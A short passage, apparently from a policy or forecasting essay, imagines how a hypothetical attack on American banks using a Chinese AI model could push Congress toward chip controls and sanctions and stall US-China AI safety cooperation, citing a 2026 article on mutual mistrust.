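A different incident could make the later dates look very different. Suppose criminals had used a Chinese model to attack only American banks. Congress might act just as quickly, but it would probably start with tighter chip controls and sanctions on China. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and accusations of AI theft between the two countries even without such an attack. After one, cooperation might stop at a few messages through the channel, and a finished treaty text would make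 little difference.
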